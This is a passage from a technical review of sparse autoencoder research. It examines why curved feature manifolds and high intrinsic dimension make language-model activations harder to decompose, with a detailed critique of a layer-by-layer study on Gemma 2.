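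This complicates comparisons between layers. One layer may have a lower error than another partly because its activations still depend more closely on the current token, even if the model has not organised them any better. None of this means that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and the authors explicitly do not claim that.

Damage to the model's predictions is not a useful measure for random models, which predict text badly with or without an SAE. In trained models, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much this measure depends on learning the dictionary. Freezing either the encoder or the dictionary directions at random values increased the damage only modestly. SAEs whose dictionary directions could move only slightly from random starting points closely matched ordinary ReLU SAEs and sometimes did better. An SAE can therefore preserve most of a model's predictions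 with directions that training has barely changed.

### What to measure alongside the spectrum

The first thing to add is how far the activations are from Gaussian. Their lengths already show that they are not Gaussian. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that the longest residual-stream activation in its training data was about 15 times as long as the median. Gaussian data would practically never contain such a point. Gaussian lengths vary most when all the variance is in one direction, and even then the point would be about ten standard deviations from the mean.

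But data can be non-Gaussian without being sparse. Multiplying each point of the Gaussian dataset by a random number that is occasionally very large makes the lengths highly uneven but leaves the directions as evenly spread as before. Each point is exactly as hard to reconstruct, relative to its length, as it was. Points on a curve are also far from Gaussian but may still need many straight directions.

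A direct estimate of sparsity is therefore also necessary. Deng and colleagues fitted each data point as a sparse sum of directions. They divided the total strength of each point's active directions by the strength of the strongest one, then averaged over all points. If all active features are equally strong, this gives the average number of active features per point. A second version adds a penalty for reconstruction error. Both versions separated synthetic sparse data from non-sparse data.

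However, the estimates matched the true number of active features only up to about 20, then levelled off. Many SAEs use 32 or more active directions, a range in which the method would be most useful but its estimates are least informative. Deng and colleagues also warn that sparse data begins to look Gaussian when the number of features is much larger than the number of dimensions.

Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee that an SAE will find the right features, because recovery also depends on how the features occur together. Dorrell derives a condition that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Features meet it easily if, when one is off, the others can still take their full range of values. Two features that are never off at the same time can fail it if their directions are similar, and the dictionary then tends to merge them. Covariance measures how two features vary together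 on average, but not which values one takes while the other is off.

The last quantity to estimate is how much of the variance is dense. Suppose a fifth of a layer's variance is Gaussian noise spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, and the rest is an exact sum of 32 features per token. An SAE with k = 32 that uses all its active directions for the features will leave about 20 percent of the variance unexplained, and a wider dictionary will barely reduce this error. If that fifth came from rare features, the spectrum could be identical, but a wider dictionary could remove the error as long as the total number of active features stayed within k.

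The number of active features may vary within a layer. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and they suspect that those activations contain more features. If so, the same layer would be harder to decompose on longer texts, and a spectrum computed over all tokens would average out the difference between early and late ones.

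## Why curved features need many dictionary directions

A feature can vary in a smooth, orderly way and still not fit on one direction. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle in which Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, whereas values along a single direction form a line with two ends. Researchers use the term "feature manifold" for a feature whose values form a curve or surface.

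According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and co-authors found circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and co-authors found that copying only the circle's plane from one prompt's activation into another's had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. GPT-2 small also has clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 prompts about days correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it. The months could instead be twelve separate features whose overlaps happen to form a ring, since Prieto and co-authors produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

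Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves and surfaces for temperatures, ages, years and colours at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. They found these shapes using template sentences in which little varied except the concept. This makes the shapes easy to see but doesn't show how much of an ordinary activation they account for.

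### Covering a circle

An SAE can represent a circle exactly with four directions (up, down, left and right), using at most two for each point. It can also place many directions around the circle and use only the nearest one for each point. The table shows the benefit of adding directions on a circle of radius 1, assuming the directions are evenly spaced and the encoder is perfect.

| Directions | Error with one active direction | Average total strength for an exact reconstruction |
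|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 directions on points from a circle. The larger SAEs placed more directions around the circle, each active on a shorter arc, and the training loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of directions. Four directions already allow an exact reconstruction, so the further drop in loss comes from a smaller penalty on total strength, which can fall by about a fifth (last column).

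Covering a manifold with local directions in this way is called tiling. Tiling can still be interpretable. For example, seven directions, one for each day of the week, would be easy to name. But the names wouldn't show that the days form a cycle, and a continuous quantity has no natural number of pieces.

Intrinsic dimension alone doesn't determine how many directions a curve needs. The earlier curve with coordinates from cos t to sin 50t is one-dimensional, like the circle. Representing it exactly takes 200 directions, two for each of its 100 coordinates, with up to 100 active at once. Because the curve is about 29 times as long as the circle, tiling it to an error of 0.6 percent with one direction active at a time would take about 700 directions, compared with 24 for the circle.

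### The gap between a surface and its tangent plane

Zaher and colleagues give a more general argument for why curvature causes error. Near any point on a smooth surface, the best flat approximation is the tangent plane. At a distance r from the point, the gap between the surface and the plane is about half the curvature times r². On a circle of radius 1, the gap is 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.02 at a distance of 0.2.

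Halving the size of the patches cuts this gap to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. On a curve this takes twice as many patches, but on a 15-dimensional surface it takes 2^15, or 32,768, times as many. By this argument, intrinsic dimension determines how fast error falls as the dictionary widens, while curvature determines how much error there is to remove. Zaher and colleagues' experimental results on synthetic manifolds are consistent with this.

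The other way is to let more directions be active at once. With t₁ to t_d as coordinates on the tangent plane, the surface's position near the point has d linear terms and a quadratic term for every product tᵢtⱼ, including the squares. There are d(d+1)/2 such products, and the surface can bend in a different direction for each. A sparse code therefore has enough active directions to follow any such bending if

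k ≥ d + d(d+1)/2

| Intrinsic dimension d | Tangent directions | Second-order directions | Active directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| 7 | 7 | 28 | 35 |
| 15 | 15 | 120 | 135 |

An SAE with k = 32 can thus follow any 6-dimensional surface to second order, but not every 7-dimensional one. Zaher and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimensions of roughly 15 to 26 at six layers of Gemma 2, so an SAE with k = 50 would be well below the threshold for surfaces of those dimensions.

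This threshold is a worst case. A sphere of any dimension bends in only one extra direction, so a 15-dimensional sphere needs 16 active directions, not 135. A layer that is a sum of separate features also needs far fewer. For example, fifteen independent circles in perpendicular planes have a combined intrinsic dimension of 15, but their coordinates never multiply one another, and 30 active directions reconstruct the sum exactly. An intrinsic dimension estimate of 15 for a whole layer is consistent with all of these cases.

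Zaher and colleagues also argue that below the threshold some error would remain even with an infinitely wide dictionary. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' observation that such a dictionary could include a direction for every activation. As Shi and colleagues point out, curvature alone doesn't establish a nonzero error floor. Zaher and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious and easier to defend. It says that extra width reduces the error only slowly over the widths anyone can train. In a high-dimensional layer, the practical difference between an error that never disappears and one that shrinks this slowly may be small.

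### Common manifolds and rare features

If tiling a common manifold keeps lowering the loss, it could use up directions that the SAE would otherwise spend on rare features. Michaud and colleagues adapt a model by Brill to work out when this happens. They assume that each dictionary direction serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, and they acknowledge that real features violate this. Training then amounts to dividing N directions among the features so as to minimise

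Σ pᵢ · L(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often the i-th most common feature occurs, nᵢ is the number of directions it gets, and L(nᵢ) is the feature's remaining loss.

When a feature is simply present or absent, one direction achieves all the loss reduction possible for that feature. The best SAE therefore gives one direction to each of the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+φ)), the reducible part of the loss falls as N^(−φ).

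For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on each feature falls gradually, as n^(−β). At the optimum, moving a direction from one feature to another gains nothing, so pᵢ · nᵢ^(−(1+β)) has to be the same for every feature. It follows that nᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+φ)/(1+β)), which leads to two regimes:

- If β is above φ, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^(−φ).
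- If β is below φ, the most common features each take a fixed share of the dictionary however wide it becomes. The number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+φ)), and the loss falls as N^(−β).

For example, with φ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features found grows as N^0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds five times as many. The most common feature alone takes up about a third of the directions.

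Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were either present or absent, with φ = 0.5 and β much smaller. An SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features, so about 97 million directions went to the manifold. Setting β = 0.05 would account for this result. The last direction added to the manifold would then lower the loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the frequency of the most common feature, roughly as much as finding the three-millionth feature would.

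The loss still follows a smooth power law in this regime, so a smooth scaling curve is not evidence that a wider SAE is finding new features at the same rate.

### Are real SAEs in the bad regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave this open because nobody knows φ or β for a real model. To estimate β, they trained SAEs on hollow spheres and found a value of about 0.05 for spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions. On the higher-dimensional spheres, an SAE could use at least 10,000 directions before the loss levelled off.

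Their estimates of φ are more speculative. One uses the scaling exponents of language models and gives 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the study. Another uses how often the directions in two published Gemma 2 SAEs are active. These frequencies fell with rank as powers of −0.57 and −0.74, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as a φ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the power is −(1+φ), so these slopes would make φ negative and put the SAEs in the good regime. Tiling could also flatten the slope by splitting common features into rarer pieces, so the measurement doesn't establish which regime the SAEs are in.

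Michaud and colleagues consider another experiment the strongest evidence against the problem. All points on a hollow sphere are equally far from the centre, but a real feature can vary in strength. When they let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped benefiting from extra directions at about two per dimension of the subspace, which is enough for a positive and a negative direction along each axis.

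A likely reason is that these encoders use a fixed threshold. Suppose a direction is active when its score exceeds 0.4. At radius 2, it is active on points up to 78 degrees away, but at radius 0.5 only up to 37 degrees, so the piece of the manifold it covers changes with the radius. TopK instead keeps the highest scores, and, ignoring biases, doubling an activation's length doesn't change their order. TopK SAEs might therefore keep tiling the manifold even when the radius varies, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test them.

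Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Directions that tile a low-dimensional manifold should point almost the same way as their neighbours, but few directions in these SAEs did. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they checked more closely, that neighbour was always dead, and many of the surviving directions responded to single digits or letters. They wonder whether this SAE had started to tile a manifold and then lost some of the directions during training.

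### How trained SAEs divide known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues started from manifolds they had already found in Llama 3.1 8B and distinguished three ways dictionary directions can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of directions spans the manifold's subspace, and the same group is active at every point. In *shattering*, different directions cover separate regions with almost no overlap. In *dilution*, many partly redundant directions cover overlapping regions.

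They trained SAEs of five designs, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, with k between 64 and 256. For each manifold, they picked dictionary directions one at a time, each time taking the one that explained most of the remaining variance. If the SAE had captured the manifold, the explained variance would have levelled off once the number of chosen directions reached the subspace's dimension. On average it levelled off well beyond that number, which indicates dilution. For the years manifold, most SAEs had some directions that responded to the final digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

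All the SAEs in this analysis explained more than 85 percent of the variance overall, so an SAE can have low reconstruction error and still fragment features. But this result doesn't show that Michaud and colleagues' bad regime is real. A manifold that takes up several times as many directions as it needs still uses only a small fraction of a dictionary of tens of thousands, and the averages don't show where extra directions go as the dictionary widens.

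In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that capture was best near k = 4, the number of active directions in their setup. Smaller values shattered the manifolds and larger ones diluted them. So although raising k should lower error according to the tangent-plane argument, it can also make individual features harder to read.

The directions that represent a curved feature can sometimes be regrouped afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues grouped directions by how often they were active together or excluded one another. This separated days, colours and temperatures in Llama, while grouping directions by the angle between them failed. It also found a previously unknown group of directions for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still regard the method as a workaround because many directions respond to a mixture of features.

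### Dictionaries designed for manifolds

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design makes assumptions about the shape of the features it can find. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle and all have the same intrinsic dimension. Assuming equal dimension is a problem if one token's activation contains two simple features and another's contains a circle and a six-dimensional feature. The first needs two active directions and the second at least eight, but TopK gives both the same number. Letting the number vary isn't enough by itself. JumpReLU SAEs do this, and the ones Bhalla and colleagues tested still diluted the manifolds.

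*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) changes the basic unit of the dictionary to a block of b directions. The encoder selects the k blocks with the greatest combined strength, and each direction in a selected block can take any positive or negative value. One block can therefore represent a whole circle. Its combined strength shows how strongly the feature is present, and the individual values show where on the circle the activation lies.

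They tested this on sums of known manifolds, such as circles, spheres and tori, by measuring how much of each manifold's variance the best-matching unit recovered.

| Method | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Three block designs | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE, an earlier multi-dimensional design | 0.71 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA, a mixture model | 0.38 |

The best possible score was 0.99. MFA did worst because it assumes each activation comes from one component, not from several added together. When Fel and colleagues summed the components' contributions instead of averaging them, MFA's score rose to 0.88. Allowing negative values and selecting whole blocks raised SMixAE's score to 0.85. The test favours block designs because the data consist of the kind of sum they assume, but it shows that an SAE's fragmentation can come from its design rather than from the data.

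The manifolds in real networks aren't known, so Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe an activation to within 20 percent error. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits because one label identifies several directions. Specifying which 32 of 16,384 separate directions are active takes about 330 bits, while specifying 8 of 4,096 blocks of four takes about 81. For DINOv3, an image model, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, which were always shorter than those using single directions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

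A block dictionary also described the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an older image network, more coherently. Individual neurons and ordinary SAE directions each respond to a narrow range of orientations, but one block covered the full circle. The circle extended through more than two dimensions, and its first three frequencies, which take two dimensions each, accounted for only 89 percent of the block's variance. A feature with an intrinsic dimension of 1 can therefore fail to fit in a block of three or four directions.

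Changing the design thus removes much of the fragmentation, at least in synthetic data and image models. It is less clear whether the change lowers reconstruction error. An ordinary SAE with the same number of active directions can use any combination of them, so in principle it can reconstruct at least as well as one restricted to blocks. Each block is also still flat, so it misses any bending outside its subspace. The only real networks Fel and colleagues tested were image models, so their results don't show how much blocks would help with language.

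Zaher and colleagues propose dictionaries whose directions change across the manifold, like a set of local maps. They would train these dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions instead of minimising squared distance. They suggest this as future work and have not tested it.

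## The layer-by-layer test on Gemma 2

Zaher and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how much high intrinsic dimension and high curvature make a layer harder for an SAE. For every layer of two language models, they compared the geometry of the activations with the width exponent, which measures how quickly reconstruction error falls as the dictionary widens. Intrinsic dimension and curvature both predicted the width exponent well, and curvature did better. They did not measure the participation ratio or the spectral exponent, so their results are not direct evidence about either.

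### The SAEs and their width exponents

The study used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. It covers the residual stream at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 312 SAEs, and at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, with 532. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, 16,384 directions and either 65,536 (in the 2B model) or 131,072 (in the 9B model). Each width has several SAEs with different sparsities. Three layers of each model have more widths, up to about a million directions.

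Zaher and colleagues interpolated between sparsities to estimate each layer's error at k = 50. With two widths, the width exponent is then essentially the slope between two points on a logarithmic plot. If L₁ is the error at the smaller width n₁ and L₂ the error at the larger width n₂,

α ≈ ln(L₁/L₂) / ln(n₂/n₁)

For example, an error that falls from 0.30 to 0.25 between 16,384 and 65,536 directions gives an exponent of 0.13. The researchers instead fitted all the sparsities at a layer together, but their exponents were within 0.01 of this formula's at every layer.

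An error floor makes the slope smaller than the underlying exponent. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2025) gives the unexplained share of the variance at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B as 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317), where n is the width and 0.186 is the floor. The exponent is 0.317, but the curve falls from 0.31 at 16,384 directions to 0.25 at 131,072, a slope of only 0.10. A layer can therefore have a small exponent in the Gemma study either because its error falls slowly or because a large floor hides a faster fall.

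Tokens with very large activations could have created a false link between geometry and error, so the researchers limited their influence on both. They divided each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, then dropped the highest and lowest 5 percent before averaging. Before measuring geometry, they dropped the longest and shortest 5 percent of activations. Measuring error instead by the angle between activation and reconstruction, which ignores length, changed the R² for left-out layers by at most 0.03.

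They measured geometry on a separate part of C4, a large collection of web pages. For reconstruction error, they also used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The error followed nearly the same pattern across layers on both collections.

### Two estimators of curvature

Four numbers describe the geometry of each layer. The first is intrinsic dimension, which Zaher and colleagues estimated with TwoNN. The second, heterogeneity, is how much the TwoNN estimate varies among an activation's 50 nearest neighbours. The other two are estimates of curvature, and both use the layer's median TwoNN estimate as m, the dimension of the local flat patch.

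The first, multi-scale curvature, compares a small neighbourhood with a larger one:

1. Take an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and find the m perpendicular directions that capture the most variance around it. Record the share of the variance that these directions miss.
2. Do the same with the 200 nearest neighbours, keeping m the same.
3. Subtract the first share from the second, and replace a negative result with zero.
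4. Average over all the activations.

On a circle, m is 1. If the 30 nearest neighbours of a point extend about 6 degrees to either side, the tangent line leaves only 0.15 percent of their variance unexplained. The 200 nearest neighbours then extend about 38 degrees to either side, and the line leaves 6.5 percent of their variance unexplained. The multi-scale curvature is the difference between these two shares, about 0.06. On a straight line, both shares would be zero.

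The second estimator, tangent variation, measures how quickly the flat patch turns:

1. Fit an m-dimensional patch to each activation's 50 nearest neighbours.
2. Compare that patch with the patches at the activation's five nearest neighbours. For each pair, average the squared sines of the angles between the two patches.
3. Average over the five pairs and then over all the activations.

The result is 0 if neighbouring patches are parallel and 1 if they are perpendicular. It is 0.03 for two points 10 degrees apart on a circle. The two curvature measures have a correlation of 0.98 across Gemma 2's layers, so they can barely be distinguished using this data.

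### How closely geometry follows the exponent

In both models, the width exponent is high at the input, falls to a low in the middle layers, rises to a peak about five-sixths of the way through, and is low again in the final layers. The peak value is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found at the same relative depth in GPT-4.

Zaher and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts each layer's exponent from the logarithm of a geometric measure. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the exponent between layers that the line accounts for. The "left out" columns give the R² when each layer's exponent is predicted by a line fitted to all the other layers.

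| Measure | 2B | 2B, left out | 9B | 9B, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Tangent variation | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| All four together | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

A wider dictionary helps less where dimension or curvature is higher. Multi-scale curvature remained the best single measure at every sparsity from 16 to 75 active directions. Adding the other three measures helped little because all four mostly rise and fall together.

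Even with an R² of 0.81, predictions of the exponent can be wrong by enough to matter in practice. The paper's model-comparison statistics imply that the exponent has a standard deviation of about 0.10 across the layers of the 9B model, so a prediction from intrinsic dimension is typically off by about 0.045 and one from curvature by about 0.03. If the predicted exponent is 0.15 but the true one is 0.105, an eightfold increase in width removes 20 percent of the decomposition's error instead of the predicted 27 percent.

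Zaher and colleagues left the first layer of the 9B model out of a later analysis because the wider SAE at that layer had a higher error than the narrower one at k = 50. The standard deviation in that analysis was only about 0.07, so the layer seems to have contributed roughly half of the variance in the main one. The relation still held without it, with an R² of 0.88 for intrinsic dimension and 0.95 for curvature.

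### The last layers

The level of the error follows intrinsic dimension less closely than the exponent does. In Gemma 2, reconstruction error rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle, dips, and then rises sharply in the last few layers. Intrinsic dimension also peaks in the middle, as *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found in six other models, but it then declines towards the end, so it fits the error's first peak but not its second rise. Allowing more active directions lowers the error at every layer but doesn't change the shape of the profile, so the rise at the end isn't specific to one sparsity.

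Curvature climbs through the early layers and then stays level. It may fit better because it doesn't fall at the end, but a level measure can't explain why the error dips and rises again, or why the exponent peaks five-sixths of the way through the model. Much of curvature's high R² probably comes from the early layers, where curvature climbs while the exponent falls.

The researchers also predicted the error itself, across all the SAEs of each model. Using one measure at a time, they got an R² between 0.72 and 0.89 on held-out data. These predictions also used each SAE's width and sparsity, which alone account for much of the variation, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference between layers comes from geometry.

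### Predicting unseen stretches of layers

Neighbouring layers of a transformer are very similar, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. In Gemma 2, the exponents of adjacent layers have a correlation of 0.96 in the 2B model and 0.99 in the 9B model. Almost any quantity that changes smoothly with depth can therefore predict one missing layer easily. A cubic curve in depth, which uses no information about geometry, has an R² of 0.93 in the 2B model and 0.97 in the 9B model. In both models, this is higher than the R² for intrinsic dimension.

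Zaher and colleagues therefore divided each model into four blocks of consecutive layers and predicted each block from the other three. In the stricter version, they also left out the layers next to the block being predicted. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing the average exponent for every layer.

| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, missing blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, missing blocks |
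|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Every geometric measure did better than every depth curve on the missing blocks. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together did much better than anything else except all four measures combined, which scored about the same. Intrinsic dimension alone did poorly. With SAEs trained on three quarters of the layers, it predicted only a modest part of the variation in the rest.

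The depth curves are also a weak baseline. Two of the four blocks are at the ends of the network, so the curves have to extrapolate beyond the layers used to fit them, which polynomials often do badly. A harder comparison would predict each layer of the 9B model from the exponent at the same relative depth in the 2B model. The two profiles have a similar shape, so this might work well without using any geometry. The scores are somewhat noisy. In the 9B model, removing the neighbouring layers raised the score of the two-measure combination from 0.91 to 0.96, although it left less data for the fit.

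Zaher and colleagues also ran a test that allowed for the smoothness of both profiles. They shifted the exponents along the layers, wrapping around at the ends, which preserves the profile's smoothness but breaks its alignment with the geometry. In both models, the true alignment gave a better match than every shifted one. The p-values are therefore 1/26 (0.038) for the 2B model and 1/41 (0.024) for the 9B model, the smallest this test can give. They are much weaker evidence than the p-values below one in ten billion from the ordinary regressions, which treat layers as independent.

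Finally, the researchers removed the variation that a flexible curve in depth could explain and tried to predict the rest from geometry. This failed in both models, and depth also failed to predict what geometry had left unexplained. Only 0.8 to 3.7 percent of the variation remained to be predicted, and much of that was measurement noise. Within a single model, depth and geometry are too closely related for regression to show which one matters.

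### From one model to the other

A relation fitted on one model also worked on the other. With multi-scale curvature as the only predictor, the line fitted on the 2B model predicted the 9B model's exponents with an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.93 for the best possible line for the 9B model. In the other direction, the figures were 0.97 and 0.98. Zaher and colleagues scaled the second model's measurements by the first model's average and spread, so they didn't adjust the line to the model it was predicting. They report no transfer for intrinsic dimension alone.

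This makes it unlikely that the relation is an accident of one network. But the two models belong to the same family, and their SAEs come from the same collection. Zaher and colleagues suggest testing Llama, Mistral and Qwen next. It is also unknown whether the relation holds for TopK SAEs, or for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks.

### The fitted floors

Six layers have enough widths to estimate an error floor: 5, 12 and 19 in the 2B model, and 9, 20 and 31 in the 9B model. For each layer, the researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' full scaling law to the errors at up to seven widths and nine sparsities. In both models, the layer with the highest floor also had the highest intrinsic dimension and curvature, and the layer with the lowest floor had the lowest of both.

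Three layers can be ordered in six ways, so an unrelated measure would match the order of the floors in both models about once in 36 tries. This is modest support for a link between geometry and the floor. Intrinsic dimension and curvature rank the layers in the same order, so the floors can't show which is responsible.

Unequal training makes the floors less certain. The SAEs with 16,384 directions were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,768 to 524,288 directions on 8 billion, and those with about a million on 16 billion. Wider dictionaries need longer training, and by a rule that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, the million-direction SAEs would have needed about 60 billion tokens to be as well trained as the narrowest ones. Undertraining raises the error of a wide SAE, which flattens the curve and can look like a floor.

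Zaher and colleagues removed points where error rose with width or where the improvement was irregular, since no scaling law of this form allows either. This left 193 of 212 points, and most of those removed were at the two largest widths. The filter removes the most obvious training failures, but not an SAE whose error is slightly too high and still falls regularly as width increases.

The same problem affects the exponents. By Gao and colleagues' rule, the wider SAE at an ordinary layer of the 9B model needed about 15.5 billion tokens to be as well trained as the narrower one, but it was trained on 8 billion. Zaher and colleagues argue that the training schedule changes the size of the exponents but not whether geometry predicts them. That holds if undertraining affects every layer about equally. If SAEs take longer to train on layers with complicated geometry, slower training could explain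 some of geometry's apparent effect on the exponents.

### Manifolds with known geometry

In a trained model, nobody can change the curvature of a layer and leave its dimension alone. Zaher and colleagues therefore generated 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each point starts as a list z of d random numbers between −1 and 1, and becomes

x = Uz + (a/16) · Σ vⱼ cos(wⱼ · z + φⱼ)

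The first term places the point in a flat d-dimensional subspace. The second term bends this subspace by adding 256 waves, each of which pushes the point along its own random direction vⱼ. The intrinsic dimension is exactly d, which ranged from 4 to 16. The amplitude a controls the amount of bending and ranged from about 0.3 to 5, independently of d, except in 13 completely flat manifolds.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on each manifold with k = 32 at five widths from 256 to 4,096. They supplied fresh points at every step and used the same stopping rule at every width, so this experiment avoids the unequal training budgets of Gemma Scope. The regressions include only the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions because, by the tangent-plane argument, 32 active directions can follow any bending in a manifold of six or fewer dimensions.

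| What the regression predicts | R², dimension alone | R², curvature alone | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at the largest width | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

So intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast error fell, and curvature had more influence on how much error remained. The flat manifolds had less than 0.002 percent error. Because the researchers set the dimension and curvature, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any correlation across layers.

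This result differs from the one on Gemma 2, where curvature was the better predictor of the rate. Zaher and colleagues propose that curvature raises the floor, which lowers the slope between two widths, as at layer 20 of the 9B model. But they also measured the rate on the artificial manifolds as a plain slope, with no floor term. If curvature acted mainly by raising a floor, it should have lowered those slopes too, yet it explained only 9 percent of their variation. A simpler explanation is that curvature multiplies the error by a similar factor at every width. That would raise the error at the largest width without changing the slope or creating a floor, but it wouldn't explain why curvature predicted the rate better in Gemma 2.

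The error at 4,096 directions is also only that of the widest SAE the researchers trained, and they acknowledge that it is not a measured floor.

### Bending also raises linear dimensionality

The artificial manifolds separate curvature from intrinsic dimension, but not from the variance spectrum. Bending a flat sheet moves variance out of its original d dimensions and into the rest of the space. For d = 10, the formula implies that the waves contribute about 1 percent of the variance at the smallest amplitude and nearly 80 percent at the largest. The participation ratio should therefore tend to rise with the amplitude. The researchers didn't try a regression on the participation ratio, which might have predicted the remaining error about as well as one on curvature.

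The experiment also leaves out flat data with many dimensions. A flat manifold with at most 16 dimensions needs at most 16 active directions, and the SAEs had 32, so near-perfect reconstruction was almost guaranteed. Gaussian data in 1,000 dimensions is also flat, but no dictionary of realistic width can reconstruct it well with 32 active directions. If a real layer contains a lot of such dense variation, reconstruction error could be high even without curvature.

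### What the curvature measure may be detecting

Multi-scale curvature might also respond to such dense variation. A patch of about 20 dimensions has to capture most of the local variance among 30 neighbours, because that variance can occupy at most 30 dimensions. Among 200 neighbours, the variance can spread over up to 200 dimensions, so the same patch may miss most of it, which would raise the measured curvature even if the cloud is flat.

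In a flat space with thousands of dimensions, an activation's neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance from it, in nearly perpendicular directions. In the extreme case, where the distances are equal and the directions exactly perpendicular, a patch with m = 20 captures 20/30 of the variance in the small neighbourhood and 20/200 in the large one. The multi-scale curvature is then 0.57, about nine times the value for the circle in the earlier example. Tangent variation can also be high in a flat space, because two patches fitted to different random samples would be nearly perpendicular. The effect is smaller for real neighbours, which share many of the same points.

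The problem arises only if m is lower than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary. This is plausible because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the size of the surrounding space has little effect on this bias, so the 9B model's longer activation vectors shouldn't distort its comparison with the 2B model. Noise can instead raise the estimates. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* drew no conclusions from any of its intrinsic-dimension measurements because the calibration errors were so large. In Gemma 2, an error in the TwoNN estimate would also affect both curvature measures, because the same estimate sets m.

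A second reason to expect curvature to do well is that it resembles SAE error. Curvature is measured from the share of variance that a local flat patch does not capture, and an SAE's reconstruction error is what a small set of straight directions does not capture. The two quantities still differ, because Zaher and colleagues computed curvature without using any SAE and used it to predict how error changes with width, not the error itself. But a measure of local linear error is much more closely related to SAE error than a count of dimensions is, so curvature's higher R² is weaker evidence that bending matters than it first appears.

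If the curvature measure partly reflects how many dimensions the local variance occupies, it is related to the participation ratio computed on small neighbourhoods instead of the whole layer. A direct test would add the participation ratio, the effective rank and the spectral exponent to the same regressions, and would need fairly little computation because it would use the same activations and the same blocks of missing layers. Until someone does this, the Gemma results fit two explanations. SAEs may improve slowly at some layers because the activations there lie on curved surfaces, or because they vary in too many directions.

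### Distance and the model's predictions

All four measures use straight-line distance between activations. Zaher and colleagues argue that a more meaningful distance would depend on how much the model's next-token probabilities change between two activations. Two activations can be far apart in a straight line and lead to the same prediction, or be close together and lead to different ones.

Calculating this other distance takes a lot of compute because it requires the derivatives of all the later layers at every activation, so the researchers left it for future work. Some of the curvature they measured could have no effect on the output.

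### Changes between versions

The study's conclusions have become more cautious. In an earlier abstract, listed by the ICML 2026 conference, Zaher and colleagues wrote that any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold "must leave behind" an irreducible error. In the abstract of the November 2026 version, they changed this to "can leave behind". They also changed their description of the wall from "not a finite-resource ceiling" to "not merely" one, and added the comparison with depth and the artificial manifolds to the abstract.

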